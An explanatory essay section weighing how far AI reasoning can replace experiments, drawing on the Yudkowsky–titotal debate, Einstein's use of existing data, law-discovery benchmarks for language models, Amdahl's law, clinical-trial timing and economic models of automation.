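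One of titotal's alternatives, the accelerating spaceship, helps Yudkowsky's argument. It is close to the idea Einstein began with in 1907, that gravity and acceleration have the same effects inside a small closed room. Footage of two different objects falling side by side would hint at this, because everything in an accelerating spaceship appears to fall equally fast. So the right hypothesis is easier to reach than titotal suggests. But if Einstein was right, no footage from inside a small room can show whether the room is on a planet or in a spaceship.

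### Simplicity, incidental detail and the scientific literature

Some of Yudkowsky's defenders reply that general relativity is simpler than it looks. Given quantum mechanics and special relativity, they argue, a long-range force that attracts all matter has to behave much as general relativity says. A system that knew the rest of physics might therefore need very little evidence about gravity itself. But it couldn't learn the rest of physics from footage of the apple. As an explanation of that footage alone, general relativity is longer than Newton's theory, which is longer than "things accelerate downwards at a constant rate". A system that prefers the simplest explanation can therefore choose the wrong law when measurements are coarse.

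Another reply is that images contain much more than the apple's position. For example, a moving apple smears slightly while the camera's shutter is open. If the shutter stays open for a sixtieth of a second, an apple falling at 1 metre per second leaves a smear 17 millimetres long, and the smear in the next frame is about 5 millimetres longer. Two frames could reveal acceleration this way, although two positions alone could not. This makes the modest claim about Galileo's law quite plausible.

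Incidental detail also adds unknowns. The shape of a bent blade of grass depends on its weight relative to its stiffness, so a blade twice as stiff under twice the gravity would bend the same way. A photograph can't separate the two effects unless the viewer knows the grass's stiffness. titotal also reveals that his pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics whose code included neither Newton's law of gravitation nor general relativity, so a convincing picture of an apple is evidently possible in a world without either.

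In practice, a system could read the whole scientific literature instead of starting from three frames, and titotal agrees that no real system would be as constrained as the one in the thought experiment. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, measured how much current language models remember. They described the inputs and outputs of 118 scientific problems, without showing any data, and asked for the formula. Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced the best published formula for 44.1% of them. A well-read system may need no new observations for a law that is already published, so the harder question is what it could learn beyond the literature.

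### Did Einstein need only a little data?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a reasoner can use existing data to reach conclusions not yet in the literature. They accept that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results, but say that in many cases "previous observations contain the answer already" and better thinking can find it. Their argument appears in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

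Their main example is Einstein. They say eight years passed before astronomers tested general relativity on new data, by photographing stars near the Sun during the eclipse of May 1919. They think the wait did not delay science, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. They also think Einstein was impressive because he worked from so little data.

The eight years fit a prediction Einstein published in 1911 about how far the Sun bends starlight, rather than the finished theory, which he completed in November 1915, three and a half years before the eclipse. The 1911 prediction was about half the correct value. He corrected it by completing the theory, without any new measurement of starlight, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares. But the 1911 error also shows that even Einstein could publish a wrong number when reasoning from existing data.

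Einstein did no experiments for the theory himself, but he relied on very precise ones by other people. Loránd Eötvös had shown to about one part in 20 million that different materials fall equally fast. Special relativity, Einstein's starting point, drew on decades of experiments with light and electricity. And astronomers had found, from well over a century of observations, that the closest point of Mercury's orbit to the Sun moves about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. That is about a hundredth of a degree. (titotal gives 38, the original estimate from 1859.)

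Einstein also needed mathematics that other people had developed. As Yudkowsky points out, Bernhard Riemann had worked out the geometry of curved spaces in 1854. Gregorio Ricci-Curbastro and Tullio Levi-Civita had turned it into a method of calculation, which Einstein learned with help from his friend Marcel Grossmann. Einstein and Grossmann's 1913 version of the theory had the wrong equations and gave only 18 arcseconds for Mercury. The project took Einstein eight years.

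Einstein's work therefore shows how much a thinker can learn from an archive of precise measurements. A more capable system with the same archive might well have finished in much less than eight years. But his work doesn't show that a thinker could learn as much from little data, because webcam footage of an apple would not have given him Mercury's orbit.

### Thinking of a theory and knowing it is right

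The history of Mercury's orbit also shows that a method can succeed once and then fail. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to predict an unseen planet, and observers found Neptune close to where he had said. In 1859 he proposed another unseen planet to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit. His intelligence and methods were the same in both cases, and it took further observation to show that the second planet didn't exist.

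Yudkowsky and Soares regard the demand for new observations as a safeguard that a civilisation needs because its scientists suffer from hindsight bias and sometimes cheat. They think a careful reasoner in 1915 could already tell that Einstein was right, because his theory matched Mercury's orbit without any adjustable number.

Old data can count as fully as new data, but new observations are useful even when there is no bias or cheating, because wrong theories can match the old data by luck. Suppose a wrong theory has a 2% chance of matching Mercury's orbit. If a theorist tries ten wrong theories, the chance that at least one matches is 18%. If a system tries a million, about 20,000 will match. The system can allow for this by giving complicated theories low starting odds, as Solomonoff induction does, but it then needs more evidence before it can trust any of them. A more intelligent system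 searches more theories, so it needs this correction more.

### Machines that infer laws from data

In 2019, before the current language models, Wu and Tegmark described an "AI physicist" that divided simulated worlds into regions and looked for a simple law of motion in each. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) says that systems of this kind recovered laws but typically depended on strong assumptions about physics that their designers had built in.

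Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested a more general model. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on orbits from 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Newton's formula is

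F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. In five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, all of them wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include distance at all. When Vafa and colleagues gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law.

Liu and colleagues traced the failure to the model's design, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave the model no information at the start of training about which bins were next to each other. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, the model had only a distorted map of space, so it could not calculate distances reliably. They gave their own model continuous coordinates and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. It then learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler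 did. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it began to represent Newton's forces. This makes sense because a planet's last two positions and its acceleration are enough to predict its next position, using the same formula as for the falling apple.

These results support the view that a system can fail to find a law in data that contain it. The model improved because its assumptions changed, not because it had more data. But Liu and colleagues already knew Newton's law, so they could check whether each change brought the model closer to it. A system looking for an unknown law would have to choose its assumptions without that check.

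### Language models in worlds with invented laws

Language models have read about Newton's law, so researchers now test them on laws that don't exist in nature. In *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026), an agent investigates 22 simulated worlds by releasing particles and watching how they move. To pass, it must predict new movements and explain the law. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of the worlds on the first attempt, and 50% when one success in five attempts was enough.

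More capable models learned much more from the same kind of experiments. GPT-5.4 passed 0.9% of the worlds on the first attempt, and its successor GPT-5.5 passed 21.7%. This is some of the most direct evidence that intelligence can substitute for data. The best models' failures were still mostly in worlds with hidden structure, such as invisible particles or an extra dimension. Wiemann and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to too little experimentation.

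*SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) separated the value of prior knowledge from that of data. It took 24 relationships from papers published after April 2026 and asked models to work them out from a description alone, from four preset observations, or from experiments the model chose. The score is 1/(1 + e), where e is the average error divided by the permitted error. GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.319 without data, 0.912 with four observations and 0.998 with its own experiments. So four noise-free observations added a great deal to what the model could work out by reasoning alone.

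GPT-6 Astra did much worse when Zhao and colleagues altered the laws and required the exact formula. It succeeded in 7 of 72 attempts (9.7%) with four preset observations and 12 of 72 (16.7%) with its own experiments, a difference that chance could explain. The model often fitted the results closely with a polynomial instead of finding the real formula.

The same study also shows that finding a hypothesis is much harder than testing one. When the researchers supplied a formula that combined the original and altered laws, GPT-6 Astra identified the true one after a single experiment in over 95% of cases. Without the formula, it predicted the altered laws accurately in only 30.6% of cases after eight experiments of its own. This rose to 65.3% when it was given eight preset observations instead, so part of the difficulty was that it chose its experiments poorly. A system that was better at thinking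 of hypotheses could avoid most of these experiments. However, one experiment was enough with the formula only because there were two candidates and no measurement error.

Models also have trouble selecting their best formulas. Huang and colleagues gave 14 models real scientific data on their 118 problems. The weaker models generated formulas as good as those of the leading models, but submitted worse ones. A good fit to the data was little help in choosing between formulas. When two models' formulas fitted new data differently, the better-fitting one was more scientifically valid only 53.6% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% by chance. In a nuclear-physics problem, one model's best-fitting formula included a peak that doesn't exist.

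In most of these tests, the model is told that there is a law to find. Yang, Wang and colleagues removed that hint in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026). They placed 12 models in a simulated room with balls and boxes, let them build their own instruments, and told them only to explore. In 14 versions of the room, one physical law was different. A model received credit only if it identified the law and had run experiments that supported its answer.

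GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 16.7% of attempts, and the other 11 models never succeeded. Claude Opus 5 also identified the law in 16.7% of attempts, but never with enough evidence. GPT-6 Astra usually had good evidence for what it reported, but often stopped before it had the full law. In one room, it showed that red balls attract each other but not how the attraction changes with distance. Raising the limit from 100 to 500 turns did not help, because it still stopped after about 40. When Yang and colleagues told it that laws might be altered and gave it a clue, its success rate rose to 28.6%.

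Models also reported laws that weren't there. In a room with ordinary physics, the judging model rejected 36.1% of the reports for false or unsupported claims. DeepSeek-Flash, for example, inferred that a grey tile had low friction because a ball travelled further on it, but the ball was already moving before the push.

These benchmarks can't establish the least data a far more intelligent system would need. The simulated worlds allow informative experiments, so most of the failures reflect poor judgement, which better models can overcome. These worlds are also much tidier than real laboratories, and SciGame had no measurement error.

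### Having the facts needed to use a law

Even a correct law is of little use without the numbers that go into it. Newton published his law of gravitation in 1687, but nobody could accurately calculate the pull between two known masses until Henry Cavendish measured it in a laboratory in 1798. As titotal describes, Cavendish used a ball of about 160 kilograms, a balance that twisted by a tiny angle, and an enclosure to keep out draughts. Newton could not have worked out the strength of gravity by thinking harder, because his law is consistent with any value.

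A system that has read the literature already has Cavendish's result and the values of most other constants of nature. It doesn't have a value for the friction of a particular plug or the error of one laboratory's pipette unless somebody recorded that value or something that depends on it. Intelligence can help the system identify such records, for example a video in which the plug slips.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a system could sometimes do without the missing fact by building a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true. They mention that the builders of the GPS satellites included clocks with and without Einstein's correction. This is practical when there are few possibilities. But if a design depends on ten independent yes-or-no facts, there are 1,024 combinations, and one device may not work for all of them. A device that corrects itself as it works, like the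 pinball player in the previous section, can handle many more, but only by taking new measurements.

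## How fast could the necessary experiments be run?

The calendar time a project needs depends on how long each experiment lasts and how many experiments have to wait for earlier results. If a cell culture takes a week to grow, a laboratory with enough equipment can grow a thousand in that week, but ten cultures that each depend on the previous result take ten weeks. Faster thinking may reduce the number of cultures needed or allow more of them to run at once, but it doesn't make the cells grow faster.

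### Running experiments side by side

Suppose a biologist wants the lowest dose of a drug that kills a type of cell. She has 1,000 doses to choose from, and each week-long test shows only whether one dose is enough. If she tests one dose at a time and halves the range each week, she needs ten weeks. If she tests nine doses at once, each round cuts the range to a tenth, so she needs three weeks. In general, r rounds of k tests each can find the right dose among (k + 1)^r.

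| Tests per round | Weeks | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 9 | 3 | 27 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 |
| 999 | 1 | 999 |

Going from ten weeks to three takes only 17 extra tests, but going from two weeks to one takes 937.

Tests can sometimes be run side by side without increasing the number needed. The chemist looking for one contaminated sample among a million could run all 20 of her tests on the same day if she labelled the samples with binary numbers and, for each digit, tested a mixture of the samples that have a 1 in that position, as in the scheme for finding causes.

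Other experiments have to happen in order. A chemist can't test a compound before she has made it, and a biologist who wants to know whether a mouse's grandchildren inherit a trait has to wait two generations.

### How long typical experiments take

Lei and colleagues' robots averaged about 45 seconds per practice attempt, and a single grasp would take only part of that. PoLARIS, the laboratory that makes light-emitting crystals in flowing droplets, averaged one experiment every six minutes. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that cell cultures can take days or weeks, animal experiments months, and human experiments years. Large osteoporosis trials follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, according to Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026).

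PoLARIS ran 120 experiments. The table shows how long the same number would take with other kinds of experiment, using round figures within those ranges:

| Experiment | Assumed duration | 120 one after another | Six rounds of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot attempt | 45 seconds | 1.5 hours | 4.5 minutes |
| Flow reaction | 6 minutes | 12 hours | 36 minutes |
| Cell culture | 1 week | 2.3 years | 6 weeks |
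| Mouse study | 3 months | 30 years | 18 months |
| Large clinical trial | 4 years | 480 years | 24 years |

Drug developers use many short experiments to choose the few drugs that go into long ones, so they would not run 120 large clinical trials to find one drug.

Preparation and analysis also take time. GPT-5 and Ginkgo Bioworks took six months to run six rounds of protein-making experiments, although reactions of this kind usually finish within a day. Most of the delay probably came from work before and after the reactions, which a better-organised laboratory could shorten.

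### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the overall effect of speeding up only part of a process. For a research project, it can be written as

speedup = 1 / ((1 − w)/a + w/b)

Here w is the share of the project's time spent waiting for experiments, a is how many times faster everything else becomes, and b is how many times shorter the waiting becomes.

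Suppose a project takes ten years, four of them spent waiting for experiments. If thinking took no time, the project would still take four years, a speedup of 2.5 times. If the number of experiments also fell sixfold, the median reduction in the automated-laboratory benchmarks, the wait could fall to eight months, a speedup of 15 times.

| Share of time spent waiting | Infinitely fast thinking | Also six times less waiting |
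|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times | 60 times |
| 40% | 2.5 times | 15 times |
| 80% | 1.25 times | 7.5 times |
| 95% | 1.05 times | 6.3 times |

The last column assumes that the experiments run one after another. If they all run at once, needing one-sixth as many experiments saves money but no time.

The example also treats the other six years as all thinking, though some of that time usually goes to applying for money and permission. Blekhman writes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that a biomedical grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award. If one of the six years went to applications and nothing shortened them, the project would take 20 months and the speedup would fall from 15-fold to 6-fold.

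### Can better thinking speed up the tests?

In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept Amdahl's law. They compare research to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast cuts the trip only to 1.2 hours, because choosing the groceries still takes an hour. But they expect minds that think thousands of times faster than people to notice that tests are the bottleneck and work on reducing it.

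A laboratory could speed up experiments by replacing a slow test with a faster one that is equally reliable, or by combining several tests and separating the results afterwards. It could also build a faster way of experimenting, such as a bacterium that makes every drug the AI system needs tested, so that the laboratory fills one order instead of a separate one for each drug. Engineers similarly equip space probes with general-purpose instruments because sending another probe is so expensive.

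Combining tests is statistically sound. In the earlier example from Eberhardt and colleagues, four experiments that changed several variables at once replaced seven that changed one at a time.

Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest running many quick, unreliable tests at once. If a one-week test is wrong 30% of the time, the majority result of 15 such tests is wrong 5% of the time. But if a drug harms the liver in people and not in cell cultures, tests on 15 cultures will all give the same wrong result. Running many tests therefore helps much more with random error than with the differences between cells, animals and people, which are a major reason for running clinical trials.

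Their historical example is the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read human DNA. They say it was expected to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, but finished two years early and $300 million under budget, with most of the genome mapped in the final two years.

The schedule and budget are about right, but the timing of the fastest progress is wrong. The Human Genome Project began in 1990, was due to finish in 2005, and announced its completion in April 2003 after spending about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. About 8% of the genome was not sequenced until 2022. Coverage rose from about 10% to over 90% in roughly 15 months, ending in mid-2000, and the last two years of the project went mainly to filling gaps and correcting errors.

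The burst of progress in 1999 and 2000 still supports their main point, because better machines and organisation made it possible. But the whole Human Genome Project took about 12.5 years instead of 15, so it was only 1.2 times faster than planned. The planners had also expected sequencing to become cheaper, so the original schedule already allowed for some improvement. Reading DNA is unusually easy to divide up, since laboratories can read different pieces at the same time. The example is therefore weak evidence about projects in which each experiment depends on the last.

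### Amodei's century of biology in a decade

Amodei expects powerful AI to produce the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He assumes millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and can direct laboratory work.

Amodei's forecast is about the output of a whole field, so it doesn't require each project to be ten times as fast. With enough laboratories, ten times as many projects could produce ten times as many discoveries. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool, drives more than half of biology's progress. He thinks most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once.

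He also argues that researchers often had the necessary knowledge years before a discovery. CRISPR, now a method for editing genes, comes from a bacterial immune system. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit any gene. But some of that delay was due to a lack of experiments. Researchers didn't show experimentally that CRISPR protects bacteria from viruses until 2007. The history is good evidence that better thinking would have helped, but not that it could have eliminated most of the delay.

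Amodei doubts that biology could make 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments and new equipment take time and too many things would have to work at the first attempt. For drugs, he allows for a few attempts, each taking about a year from start to finish. Ten years would allow ten such attempts in sequence, but only two if each needed a four-year trial.

### How much faster could clinical trials be?

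Teslo objects that raising a drug's chance of success doesn't necessarily shorten its trial. Only about 10% of drugs that enter clinical trials succeed. If better design raised this to 50%, developers would test an average of two drugs per success instead of ten, but each trial could take as long as before. Developers would still have to recruit patients, satisfy regulators, and wait for benefits and side effects to appear.

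She attributes the one-year figure to a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, in which Amodei said trials would go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". His estimate of about a year per drug is in his 2024 essay, so her objection still applies to his forecast.

Amodei's main reply is that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, and a standard formula supports him. In a trial that compares two equal groups, the number of events needed for an 80% chance of detecting a drug's effect is about

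events = 31.4 / (ln h)²

where h is the event rate with the drug divided by the rate without it. Suppose 10,000 people join an osteoporosis trial and 1% of untreated patients break a bone each year:

| Effect of the drug | Fractures needed | Fractures per year in the trial | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% fewer fractures | 247 | 85 | 2.9 years |
| 70% fewer fractures | 22 | 65 | 4 months |

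A much better drug could therefore make this part of the trial far shorter. The COVID vaccines, which Amodei notes were approved in nine months, had a large effect, and there were many infections to measure it by. But the formula doesn't cover recruitment or side effects that take years to appear, and it assumes the drug works from the first day. Trials may also have to compare a new drug with an existing treatment, which makes the difference between the groups smaller.

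Teslo's osteoporosis example also shows that progress can be slow even with a good preliminary test. Rats without ovaries lose bone in much the same way as women after menopause, and their responses to drugs predict human responses well. About 84% of late-stage osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. Yet only two drugs are in late-stage development, because a trial costs $500 million to $1 billion.

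Bone density gives results sooner than fractures do, but qualifying it as a substitute took 12 years. Teslo blames scattered data, weak funding and a slow regulatory process, not a lack of scientific ability. Finding a faster test, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose, may therefore save no time until regulators accept the test.

Rules can change, however. Teslo says industry leaders estimate that early trials in Australia start giving patients drugs about twice as quickly as in the United States, because most need approval from an ethics committee but not from the national regulator. Amodei also wants faster approval, and told the podcast he worries that AI will discover drugs faster than the approval process can handle them.

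### Would more research produce more progress?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science?* (2025), doubt that speeding up individual researchers will speed up science. The number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures they cite, stayed constant or slowed. They compare producing more research to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the traffic jam.

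One of their explanations is that scientists can read only so many papers. As the number of papers grows, readers concentrate on work that is already well known, and new ideas are less likely to be noticed. AI may also spread mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor report that errors in the use of machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields, even before current language models.

Their measures of progress are rough. One is based on whether later papers stop citing a discovery's predecessors, and they acknowledge that AlphaFold was not a disruptive advance by that measure. Limited human attention is also a weaker constraint on AI systems that can read every paper, although people still decide what to fund and which treatments to use. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* treats the spread and adaptation of a technology as stages separate from its invention. On this view, faster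 experiments would not remove the delays in those later stages.

### Research as a chain of tasks

The economics paper *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) tries to model these bottlenecks. It divides research into generating questions, generating ideas, designing solutions and testing them, then multiplies the productivity of the four stages, so doubling any one of them doubles the total. This assumes that better thinking makes each test more valuable. A laboratory that already has more good ideas than it can test would gain much less from better thinking.

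Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model the whole economy, including the production of new ideas, as a set of tasks that can only partly replace one another. If AI did some tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of spending that goes to those tasks, and σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. If AI took over all work that people can do at a computer, about a third of the economy, output would rise by only about 19% (the paper gives 18%).

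If σ were 0.5, the formula would match Amdahl's law with infinitely fast thinking, and the gain would be 50%. The 19% gain is lower partly because the calculation leaves out the effect of moving the people and money freed by automation to other tasks. If moving them raised the output of every remaining task by half, the total gain would be about 79%.

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations of automation over time, income per person in 2060 is only 13% above the current trend if automation continues at its historical pace. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth reaches 9.6% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones (2026) stresses in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that large gains arrive only after AI has automated the vast majority of the limiting tasks.

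These results are preliminary and depend on uncertain data. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks had been automated in each period, which they call a "heroic measurement". When they halve the estimated automation rate, the minimum amount by which machines' yearly productivity growth exceeds people's falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. The value of σ also describes the economy as a whole, not how well thought can replace tests in a laboratory, where software has often cut the number of experiments several-fold.

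### Have whole projects become faster?

It is too early to measure how much the newest AI systems shorten drug development. A project that began with the models of 2025 could not have completed an ordinary series of clinical trials by late 2026. Older projects provide some evidence, but mostly about the early stages.

Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, reports that it went from a biological target to a candidate drug for a lung disease in about 18 months, and took less than 30 months to reach the first human trial. Results from a 12-week trial with 71 patients appeared in 2025, and a larger trial normally has to follow one of that size. If conventional discovery takes four years of a 12-year project, cutting it to 18 months shortens the whole project to 9.5 years, making it about 1.3 times as fast.

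Agrawal and colleagues quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that designing a drug takes ten years on average and that AI might reduce this to months or weeks. Even if he is right about design, a new drug would still need clinical trials.

The evidence from materials research also concerns single stages. PoLARIS found its best crystals in 12 hours, and the A-Lab made 36 compounds in 17 days. Neither figure includes the time needed to turn a material into a product, which may involve months of durability testing. These laboratories have clearly shortened the search for recipes, but their results can't show how much sooner anyone will use the materials.

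### Facts and assumptions in the dispute

Some of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about AI. In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a commenter objects that Amodei seems to assume AI will be only a bit smarter than the best humans for five to ten years, when it could become far more intelligent. Amodei expects AI to help build better AI but thinks extra intelligence will bring diminishing benefits. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because it assumes earlier automation than Jones and Tonetti do.

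How fast the systems think makes little difference. In the ten-year project with one-sixth of the waiting, thinking 100 times as fast gives a speedup of 13.8, and thinking 10,000 times as fast gives 15.0. If greater intelligence also halved the remaining wait, the speedup at the higher speed would double to about 30. The speedup therefore depends more on how many slow tests a more intelligent system could avoid or replace.

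Other disagreements are about facts researchers can measure, such as how much of a project's time is spent waiting and which quick tests predict the results of slow ones. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the two groups' disagreement largely to economists' belief that bottlenecks seriously constrain growth. That belief could be right for clinical trials but wrong for materials research.

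Ageing is the hardest case, because showing that a drug helps people live longer can take decades. Amodei and Teslo agree that progress depends on finding measurements that reveal the benefit sooner. A system might find a promising one in existing medical records within days. If the records cover enough years, it could also check whether the measurement predicts how long people live. To show that a drug that improves the measurement also lengthens life, it would still need results from people who had taken such a drug.
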